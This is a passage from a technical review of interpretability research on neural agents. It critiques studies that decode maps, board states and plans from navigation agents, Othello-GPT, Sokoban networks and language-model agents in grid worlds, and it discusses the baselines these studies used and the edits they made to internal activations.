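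The choice of simple inputs must depend on the question. For a maze agent, the image-only baseline described earlier suits questions about memory. The share can also mislead when the gap between the floor and the ceiling is small. With a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.52, an error of 0.01 in the probe's score changes the share by 50 percentage points.

Outside small tasks, the ceiling is the harder part to obtain. No one can calculate the exact belief of an agent that has seen thousands of camera images, so researchers would have to train a separate network on the full history and use its score as the ceiling. If that network learned poorly, the ceiling would be too low, and the agent would appear to have recovered more of the available information than it really did.

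## Maps in the memory of blind navigation agents

It is much easier to work out what an agent could have inferred about its surroundings if the agent has no camera. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that sense only their own movement and the location of a goal, then decoded floor plans from the agents' memories. No single observation shows a wall, so a decoder can't get the floor plan from the current observation alone. The researchers also gave one agent's final memory to another agent, which then made the same trip more efficiently.

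### Navigating without sight

The agents move through digital copies of real buildings. Each episode starts in a random place, with a goal such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start". The agent can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10° or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. At every step it receives the goal's coordinates, its own coordinates and heading relative to the start, its previous action, and a signal that indicates when it is close to the goal. The network is a three-layer LSTM whose hidden and cell states together hold 3,072 numbers. The agent is rewarded for progress towards the goal and for reaching it, and no auxiliary loss encourages mapping.

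Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in 483 buildings and tested their navigation on 1,008 trips in 18 others. They report the success rate and a measure of efficiency called SPL (success weighted by path length). A successful trip scores d / max(d, l), where d is the length of the shortest route and l is the length of the agent's path, and a failed trip scores 0.

| Agent | Success (%) | SPL (%) |
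|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1 | 62.9 |
| Bug algorithm with perfect advice | 100 | 46.0 |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0 | 83.0 |

The Bug algorithm heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can get past. Even with an oracle choosing whether it turns left or right at each wall, it is less efficient than the blind agent. The blind agent also spends most of its time near walls.

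Good navigation doesn't prove that an agent has a map. *Visuospatial navigation from the bottom-up* (2024) shows that agents can find a hidden goal in an open field by choosing each movement from what they currently see, although researchers often assume that this task requires a cognitive map. The blind agents can't navigate by sight, but they might manage without a map if they have good rules for following walls and a record of what they have already tried.

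In another experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single building with fixed coordinates. These agents learned to take nearly the shortest paths, with an SPL of 99%, and did not follow walls. In a new building they never reached the goal. They had stored the building in their weights, as the maze agents of Mirowski and colleagues may have done. An agent that starts in an unfamiliar building has to collect information about it during the episode and keep that information in its activations.

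The agent's memory includes a record of collisions. The agent has no touch sensor, but it can detect a collision when a forward move changes its coordinates less than usual. A linear probe on the agent's activations identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, and with 96% accuracy using only ten of its 3,072 activation values. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, but always answering "no collision" would score higher than 50% if collisions are uncommon.

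### How much of the past the agents need

Detecting a collision requires remembering only the previous position. To test whether the agents used older information, Wijmans and colleagues limited their memory to the last k observations. At each step, they reset the LSTM's state to zero and ran only those k observations through it. With k = 1, the success rate was close to 0%. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps. Agents travel 89 metres on average in that many steps.

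The reset puts the network in a situation that never occurred in training, because the trip seems to begin in the middle, with actions the network might not have chosen from there. This unfamiliarity could explain some of the lost performance, so Wijmans and colleagues also trained new agents with a fixed memory limit. These did better than the original agents under the same limit, but even with 256 steps, the longest memory that was practical to train, they fell short of agents with unlimited memory.

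This is evidence that the agents used the older information, because removing it changed how well they navigated. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, found a similar effect in a real robot with cameras, whose success rate fell from 100% to 75% when they erased its memory every three seconds. But erasing memory removes everything in it at once, so it doesn't show which part mattered. That could be a map of the building, or just a record that going left around an obstacle has already failed.

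### Decoding a floor plan

To see whether the memory contains a map, Wijmans and colleagues froze the agent and trained a decoder to predict which squares of a 96 × 96 grid are free to walk on. The decoder is much more powerful than a linear one. Two fully connected layers turn the memory's 3,072 numbers into a coarse grid, and convolutional layers then enlarge it. They trained the decoder on the agent's memory at 30 moments in each trip through the training buildings, and tested it on the memory at the end of 5,000 trips through buildings that were new to both the agent and the decoder.

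The decoder predicts only squares within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. Its score is the intersection over union (IoU). For free space, this is the number of squares that both the true and decoded maps mark as free, divided by the number that at least one marks as free. The IoU averaged 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network given the same kind of input. If both maps mark the same number of squares as free, about half of those squares overlap at an IoU of 32.5%, and about 22% overlap at 12.5%.

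Because the test buildings are new, the decoder can't have memorised their floor plans from its labels, and the agent can't have stored them in its weights during training, both of which were possible with the fixed mazes. Any information specific to a test building must therefore come from the agent's trip through it.

The scores are still hard to judge, because an IoU depends heavily on how much of the area is free. If an agent walks down the middle of a straight corridor two metres wide, the band within 2.5 metres of its path is five metres wide, so about 40% of it is free. A decoder that marked the whole band as free would then have an IoU of about 40% without using any activations. Wijmans and colleagues don't report this baseline.

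Their own results for agents with a depth camera suggest that the problem is real. The decoder for the untrained network had a higher IoU than the one for the trained agent (42.9% against 40.1%), but its balanced accuracy in distinguishing free squares from blocked ones was only 53.1%, against 61.8% for the trained agent's decoder. Any constant answer gets 50%. These IoUs aren't directly comparable with those of the blind agents because the buildings were different, but balanced accuracy for the blind agents would have been more informative than IoU alone.

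A more accurate decoded map can also be less useful for finding a route. Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with a Mole*, planned routes on maps decoded from sighted agents. Maps from one agent had an IoU of 31.0% and gave a success rate of 37.9%, while maps from a differently trained agent had an IoU of 19.8% and gave a success rate of 66.5%. One wrongly blocked doorway can harm route planning more than many small errors along the walls that leave every doorway open, because it can cut off half a building.

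### Rooms the agent never touched

Some of the decoded maps include walls that the agent never reached. For example, when the agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder drew another parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder needs regularities in building layouts to do this, and they describe the agent's memory as necessary but not sufficient.

An ideal observer who knew how people build houses would also guess that a second wall forms a corridor there, so the correct belief given the agent's trip includes the unseen wall. It is hard to tell whether the agent or the decoder made this inference. The agent could have stored only its path and collisions, and the decoder could have learned from its labels that long walls usually have a parallel wall a metre or two away.

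Testing in new buildings doesn't solve this problem, because they have the same regularities as the training buildings. The decoder can memorise these regularities, like the fixed objects in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. The untrained-network baseline does show that typical layouts alone weren't enough, at least for this decoder, since the baseline's decoder learned from the same labels and scored 20 points lower.

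A useful comparison would be a decoder given the agent's exact path and collisions instead of its activations. Because the agent is blind, this record contains almost everything it could have learned about the building. If that decoder's maps were about as good as those decoded from the agent's memory, the memory would have kept nearly all the relevant evidence, but the comparison would give no evidence that the agent had turned it into a floor plan.

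### Past and future positions

Wijmans and colleagues also trained decoders to predict where the agent was k steps earlier or would be k steps later. Since the agent receives its current coordinates as input, the decoders predict the difference between that position and the current one. The baseline is a second set of decoders that receive activations from a different trip.

For positions 100 steps in the past, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for the baseline. As a fraction of the distance between the past and current positions, the error was 0.55, compared with 1.0 for the baseline. A decoder that always answered that the agent hadn't moved would also get 1.0. However, the baseline decoders lack the agent's current coordinates. A decoder with only these coordinates could guess that the agent had come from the direction of the start, so the 2.2-metre gap probably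 overstates how much the agent's memory contributes.

The decoders also predicted positions ten steps ahead better than the baseline did. For much longer intervals, their absolute error was about the same as the baseline's, and their relative error was worse. Wijmans and colleagues attribute this to backtracking. An agent wouldn't take a route if it could foresee that the route would fail, so we can't expect to decode from its activations that it will soon turn back.

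The decoders made larger errors about positions on excursions, stretches that roughly form a loop, than about the rest of the path. In a sample of 216 trips, 62% included at least one excursion, and excursions lasted 101 steps on average. Wijmans and colleagues conclude from the larger errors that the agent forgets excursions and keeps what matters for reaching the goal. The agent receives its exact coordinates at every step, so missing evidence can't explain the errors. But excursions are less regular than the rest of a trip, so a decoder that partly guesses from typical routes would do worse on them even if the agent remembered both equally well.

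### Giving the memory to another agent

The other kind of evidence comes from a second agent rather than a decoder. After an agent had reached its goal, Wijmans and colleagues copied its final hidden and cell states into a successor, a separately trained agent with the same architecture and sensors. The successor started where the original agent had started and had to reach the same goal. Neither the successor's reward nor its gradient affected the original agent. The test buildings were again new to both agents.

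One control group of successors began with an empty memory. The other received the memory of an untrained network that had been moved along the trained agent's path. Both groups' efficiency can be calculated from the reported difference of 13 percentage points.

| Successor's initial memory | SPL (%) | Detour removal, to the goal (m) | Detour removal, back to the start (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 72 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
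| From an untrained network | about 72 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| From the trained agent | 85.0 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The trained agent's memory also raised the success rate by 4 points. Part of the successors' 22-point improvement on the original agent's SPL of 62.9% has nothing to do with memory, because the original agent's average counts its failed trips as zero and the successors never attempted those trips. Without the failures, the original agent's average is about 66%. The 13-point difference from an empty memory is therefore a better measure of the memory's effect.

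The table's last two columns come from comparing the two agents' paths. Let D(P, Q) be the average distance from the points on path P to the nearest point on path Q. Detour removal is then

D(original, successor) − D(successor, original)

Suppose the original agent walked into a dead end and came back, while the successor walked straight past it. The points in the dead end are far from the successor's path, so they raise the first term. Every point on the successor's path is close to the original path, so the second term stays small. With the trained agent's memory, the difference was more than twice as large as with either control.

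The successors also crossed space that the original agent had not visited. On trips where the original agent had been less efficient than average, their paths were on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the original path on the way to the goal, and 0.55 metres on the way back. These distances are only about one or two forward steps, and Wijmans and colleagues report no such distances for a successor with an empty memory, which could also stray from the original path by choosing another route. A successor might also cut across a room because it learned in training that the middle of a room is usually free.

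Wijmans and colleagues also removed the coordinates, leaving the successor with only the inherited memory and its own last action. The successor could still often complete trips of up to about 5 metres. The return trip was easier in this test because turning around and walking forward was already a good start.

### What the transfer adds to the decoded map

A decoder learns from the correct floor plan and can use all of its capacity to draw it. The successor learns from reward, without a floor plan, and has to turn the inherited memory into good movements using the same kind of network as the original agent. The transfer therefore shows that a policy can use the memory's information about the building, which the decoded map alone does not show.

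The successor's use of the memory doesn't show that the original agent used this information as a map. The successor learned to read the memory during its own training, while the original agent never acts on its final memory because its trip is over. Even the earlier parts of that memory could have had a simpler use. For example, the original agent might record which side of an obstacle it has tried so that it doesn't try that side again, and a successor could use the same record to choose the right side immediately. The memory limits show that the original agent needed old information, but such a record would also explain that need.

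Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They note that their results don't meet the stricter definition of a cognitive map, which requires that an agent can reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it is starting. They also make no claim about how the network stores or reads its map. Researchers could test whether the original agent relies on a map by editing its memory mid-trip so that the decoder shows an open doorway as blocked, then checking whether the agent goes another way.

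## Changing the decoded content in Othello and Sokoban networks

When researchers edited the decoded content of networks trained on Othello and Sokoban, the networks' moves changed largely as expected from the readouts. Without such edits, an accurate probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Two 2020 studies of language networks show that a probe can accurately read information that the network makes little use of.

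### Decodable facts that a network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made a grammatical property useless for this task by keeping only sentence pairs in which it never varied. In one version, every main verb was in the past tense. They then froze the network and trained a probe to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences.

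For one recurrent design, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate on a network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses, where chance was 50%. Much of the information the probe read came from the word vectors that both networks started with, which an earlier model had learned from other text. With random starting vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal.

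In a simpler test, the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" did not affect the correct answer, but a probe could detect it from the trained network's activations well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from the language model BERT and measuring how well it still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property and then removed the directions it relied on. For a single direction w, this means replacing the activations h with

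h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

so that w · h′ = 0. They trained a new classifier on what remained and repeated the process until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for four of their six properties, with accuracies in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
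|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probe's accuracy at detecting the start of a phrase was far above the 59.3% from always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across all six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal. The last row is weak evidence about dependencies, because BERT has only 768 directions at this layer and removing almost any 738 of them ruins its predictions.

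Elazar and colleagues made these edits at BERT's final layer, so earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. The result also depended on the task. When BERT had to predict a hidden word rather than one it could see, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game.

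Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game from the earlier ones. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

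Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47%. The table shows each probe's lowest error across the layers.

| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| One hidden layer | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The probe's hidden layer hardly helped on the untrained network, so the probe was not working out the board itself from a scrambled record of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board nonlinearly.

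To find out whether the network used this representation, they changed the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations x by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(probe(x), B′) / ∂x

Here B′ is the board with one square changed, L is the probe's loss when B′ is the correct answer, and α is the step size. They compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, and counted both the illegal predictions and the legal moves it missed.

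Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not arise in legal play, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have produced the right moves for these boards by recalling similar games.

Editing a single layer would probably not have been enough, because later layers also use the activations from earlier moves, which still represent the old board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at each later layer, and got the best results by editing five layers in succession.

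### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. A linear probe then got 99.6% of squares right at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for one with the old labels.

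The labels matter so much because a linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m × p, with +1 for black and −1 for white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's turn, and no weighted sum of m and p separates these two cases from the two in which the disc is white. A probe with a hidden layer can separate them, which is why the nonlinear probes had succeeded.

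The linear probe's original score fits this explanation. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of squares. That is close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues report and the 79.6% implied by the earlier error rate. The representation had been linear all along, but the labels made it look nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

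The same mismatch can make a linear head fail on a maze agent, for example when the labels use map coordinates but the agent stores walls relative to its own position. But a researcher who tries many sets of labels may find one that works by chance or because it suits the probe, so the chosen labels need a separate test.

Nanda and colleagues ran that test by adding a multiple of the probe's vector for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc by this simple addition worked as well as gradient descent, leaving 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

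The network probably uses more than the board to predict moves. In the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete correct board. But editing the board at this stage of the game still changed the predictions as expected: there were 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, some of which don't need the whole board.

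*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the board layout from lists of moves, and their learned features were very similar.

### What the moves reveal without the flips

A predictor can get much of the board right from the list of moves, even if it ignores flipping. A square is empty until someone plays on it, and many discs still have the colour they started with. Garg used this to set a baseline for the Othello probes. Predictors trained on whether anyone had played on a square, which player had done so and how long ago got 80% of all squares right, but only 64% of the occupied ones. The maximum possible accuracy is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board.

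Garg then trained new probes on Othello-GPT.

| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black/white, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Predicting the board from disc placements alone, without tracking flips, gets about a fifth of the squares wrong. The linear black/white probe is less accurate than this, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The mine/theirs probe gets nearly all the squares right, which is strong evidence that the network does track them.

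The nonlinear probe's share of 0.45 probably understates what the network represents. Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original work used. The original nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate, which would recover about nine tenths of the headroom if the floor were the same for its test games. A better predictor that got some of the flips right would raise the floor and lower all these shares.

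### Decoding a plan in Sokoban

Othello-GPT only predicts legal moves, whereas *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that acts for reward. The agent plays Sokoban, where it has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a DRC, the type of recurrent network mentioned earlier in connection with action forecasts. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it updates all three layers three times before each move. Its training was model-free, which means it learned from reward without an explicit model of how the game works.

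For each square, the probes predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never, and the correct one comes from the rest of the episode. The simplest probe is linear and reads only the 32 numbers for that square, so it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A larger one reads a 3 × 3 patch of squares. The baselines are the same two probes applied to the raw observation of the board.

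The correct answer for most squares is "never", so Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1, which gives all five answers equal weight. The probes on the agent's activations scored far higher than the baselines. Reading the larger patch helped the baselines a lot but hardly improved the probes on the agent's activations. The network therefore seems to store what will happen at a square in the activations for that square.

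The baselines are weak, however. A patch of 3 × 3 squares reveals little about the best route, while the agent's numbers for one square can contain information from the whole grid. A large network trained on the full board might also predict the agent's route well, so the higher scores don't show that the agent has a plan.

An experiment with extra computation gives better evidence. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 additional updates, and the probes' scores rose over those updates. The board did not change, so the network had no new information about it and must have been processing what it already had. Some of the rise may have occurred because the probes were trained on activations after the last of each move's three updates, and may fit activations after the first two less well.

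The same pause also helped the agent solve more puzzles. Across versions of the agent saved during its first 50 million training steps, the pause helped more when the probes were more accurate.

Some of the examples come from boards without an agent, where nothing can move. The correct forecast for every square is therefore "never", but the decoded arrows still traced routes from boxes to targets. In these cases, the probes evidently decoded the result of a search for routes rather than a forecast of events. The routes sometimes disappeared after many steps, and Bush and colleagues could not explain why.

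### Imposing another plan

A linear probe gives answer k the score w_k · g, where g is the activations for a square and w_k is the probe's vector for that answer. Adding the vector to the activations always raises the score by the vector's squared length:

(g + w_k) · w_k = g · w_k + ‖w_k‖²

Bush and colleagues used this edit in hand-made levels with a short route and a long one. Without the edit, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had taken that step. The routes were for the agent in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

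Any large enough change to the activations might disturb the agent, so the control used random vectors scaled to about the same length as the probe's vectors. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five trained or five random probes.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
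| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, but their results varied widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, the five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Random vectors probably succeeded this often because the levels offer only two routes, so an edit that merely disrupts the squares on the short route may send the agent along the other.

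The clearest result is therefore for the box's route at layer 3, where the probe's vectors succeeded in 80.6% of levels and random vectors succeeded in 4.1%. A stricter control would add the probe's vector for a different direction at the same square. If the agent then went in that direction, disruption could not explain the change.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Even a successful edit may not show how the network normally works, because it can create activations that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the circle even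 though each coordinate is normal on its own.

Grant and colleagues tested three common ways of altering activations in language models, and all three moved the activations away from their normal distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. But it may trigger a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on real inputs, and this pathway may happen to produce the behaviour the researcher expected.

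Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an edit. By switching them off again, Liu and Chen could identify which successful edits had depended on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", these edits tended to leave the activations closer to the nearest normal ones than the other successful edits did, so checking for activations unusually far from normal would not have caught them.

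Edits optimised to produce the expected answer were especially prone to this problem. On the same task, when the planted pathways showed up as individual neurons outside their normal range, those pathways produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successes. The Othello and Sokoban edits carry less of this risk because they came from probes trained to predict the board or the agent's later moves, rather than from a search for activation changes that would produce the desired behaviour.

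The problem seems to be uncommon in some ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of edit on one grammar task. These figures may be too low because the check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal.

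*Manifold steering*, described in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), can reduce the risk by moving activations along the curve or surface on which they normally lie. For example, if a network represented compass headings as points on a ring, a straight line from north to south would pass through the centre, which stands for no heading, while a path along the ring would pass through east or west.

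### Edits that fail

Adding a probe's vector worked in the hand-made Sokoban levels, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report that they needed a more precise edit in standard difficult ones. They trained another DRC and chose the smallest change to its activations h that raises the probe's score to a target α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

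With p = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0), the score h · p is 3. The edit raises it to 10 by adding 7/25 of p to h, which gives (1.84, 1.12). Adding all of p would give (4, 4) and a score of 28. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other directions to zero. The agent acted at random if the target score was too high, and the edit had no effect if it was too low.

The probe for box directions had an F1 of 86.4%, and edits based on it moved the box as intended 49.3% of the time. The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 of 72.3%, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time. Edits tended to fail when the requested move would have left a box stuck. Counting a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked raised the rates to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

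A later analysis of the network suggests that the agent relies on its representation of its own path more than the 20.7% would indicate. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's channels, each of which holds one number for every square, and found some that became active along the agent's future path. Editing these directly changed the agent's move in 53.2% of cases, so the probe had missed much of what the network acts on. The 53.2% may still understate the channels' influence, because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

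They also erased parts of the network's memory to test whether it uses them. This keeps the activations closer to normal than adding a large vector does. They set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the previous observation. Doing this to the 59 channels that store paths lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

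An edit can also fail because the network holds the same information elsewhere. Othello-GPT could restore a disc's colour from its activations for earlier moves. In Sokoban, an edit to one square leaves the old plan in place on the other squares, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this contradiction may explain some of the failures. When they stopped editing, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it.

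A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a fact. The same is true for language-model agents, which can reread their earlier text. A negative result would be more convincing if the experiment edited every layer and position from which a probe can decode the fact, then confirmed that a newly trained probe could no longer recover the old answer.

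## Language-model agents in grid worlds

The Sokoban agents learned their game from reward, but a language model can attempt similar puzzles without such training because a prompt can include the rules and the board as text. In 2026, two overlapping groups of researchers probed gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, as it moved through printed grids. They trained their probes on recorded activations of the finished model, so they needed no stop-gradient. The prompt shows the whole grid, so it is hard to say what a readout of the agent's beliefs adds.

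### A map decoded square by square

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, printed with one token (unit of text) per square. The model must reach a goal, choosing one of four moves at each step. They also tried hiding squares the agent had not yet seen, but gpt-oss-20b then ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. When the full grid is visible, the correct belief always assigns probability 1 to the true state.

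The probe receives the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts, and the coordinates (x, y) of one square. It predicts whether that square is a wall, the agent, the goal, open, or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square gives a map.

The paper reports an accuracy of 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids for a probe with a hidden layer and 39.1% for a linear probe. Its chart has slightly different numbers, shown below in percent, and gives the 39.1% for 15 × 15 grids instead. The last two columns show how often the square with the highest probability of containing the agent or the goal was correct.

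| Grid | Hidden-layer probe | Linear probe | Agent located | Goal located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 72.4 | 20.3 | 83 | 80 |
| 9 × 9 | 69.4 | 28.7 | 45 | 52 |
| 11 × 11 | 74.7 | 31.6 | 42 | 37 |
| 13 × 13 | 70.7 | 27.6 | 27 | 40 |
| 15 × 15 | 69.0 | 39.1 | 40 | 20 |

An accuracy of about 70% is not very impressive, because a probe could predict much of the map from the coordinates alone. Walls enclose the grids, so a rule that ignores the activations could predict "wall" at the edge and "open" everywhere else. In a 7 × 7 grid with no inner walls, it would get 47 of 49 squares right, or 96%. It would do worse in a maze, but Arghal and colleagues don't report results for a probe given only coordinates or for a probe on an untrained network.

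The comparison is somewhat unfair to their probe, which seems to have favoured the rare answers. In 15 × 15 grids, it correctly labelled 72% of the squares that held an agent, but only 12% of the squares it labelled "agent" held one, so it gave that label to about six squares per grid.

The positions of the agent and the goal are a better test because they vary between grids. The probe locates the agent 40% of the time, compared with 0.4% for picking one of the 225 squares at random. The activations therefore contain at least rough information about where the agent is.

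### Why the linear probe had to fail

Arghal and colleagues infer from the linear probe's low scores that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But this probe would have failed even if the encoding were linear. Its score for answer c is

score_c = w_c · a + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

where a is the activations. The term w_c · a is the same for every square of a grid. The activations can raise the score for "wall" across the whole map, but not at one chosen square.

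Suppose a grid has two squares, one of which is a wall, and a single activation is 1 if the wall is square 1 and 0 if it is square 2. No encoding could be simpler. The probe should answer "wall" when the activation is 1 and the question is about square 1, and when the activation is 0 and the question is about square 2. It should answer "open" in the other two cases. If the score is a sum f(a) + g(square), the two "wall" cases add up to

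f(1) + g(1) + f(0) + g(2)

and the two "open" cases add up to exactly the same total. The probe therefore can't score both "wall" cases above both "open" cases. Encoding the coordinates differently would not help, since g can be any function of the square.

A linear probe can't represent the outer wall, because the squares it gives the same answer always form a convex region. If it labels all four corners "wall", it also labels everything between them "wall". On the 7 × 7 grids, the probe's 20.3% accuracy is worse than always answering "wall", which would be right on at least 24 of the 49 squares.

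The linear probe for disc colours in Othello failed for the same reason, and a hidden layer removes the limit here too. A fair test of linear encoding would train a separate linear probe for each square, with only the activations as input.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's distance from the goal, which didn't require coordinates as input. On this task, the linear probe did about as well as the one with a hidden layer. Before reasoning, R² was 0.42 for the linear probe and 0.40 for the other, although the linear probe's average error was slightly larger, at 3.40 steps compared with 3.16. The hidden layer's large advantage therefore disappeared once the probe no longer had to combine activations with a queried square. This doesn't show that the whole map is linear, because distance is a single number that depends partly on the size of the grid.

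### Moves that fit the decoded map

To see whether the agent acts on the decoded map, Arghal and colleagues computed the shortest routes on it and compared them with the agent's moves. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the true grid. The true grid, which the prompt gave, therefore matched the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did.

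Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map did worse because they had reduced each blurred position to a single square. On a conference poster, they report that more of the moves fit when they allow up to ten candidate positions. But extra candidates can only add to the moves that count as optimal, and they call this kind of test "rather loose" in the paper.

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This evidence would be weaker if many of the mistakes were also optimal on an unrelated map.

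In an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal unless the agent and the goal share a row or column. A map that placed both at random would make any given move optimal 42% of the time in the smallest grids and 46% in the largest. In a maze with only one route, that rate is 25%, because only one of the four moves is optimal. In grids with few inner walls, 88.4% of the agent's mistaken moves were optimal on the decoded map. In the mazes, where a third of all moves were mistakes, only 37.4% of the mistaken moves were.

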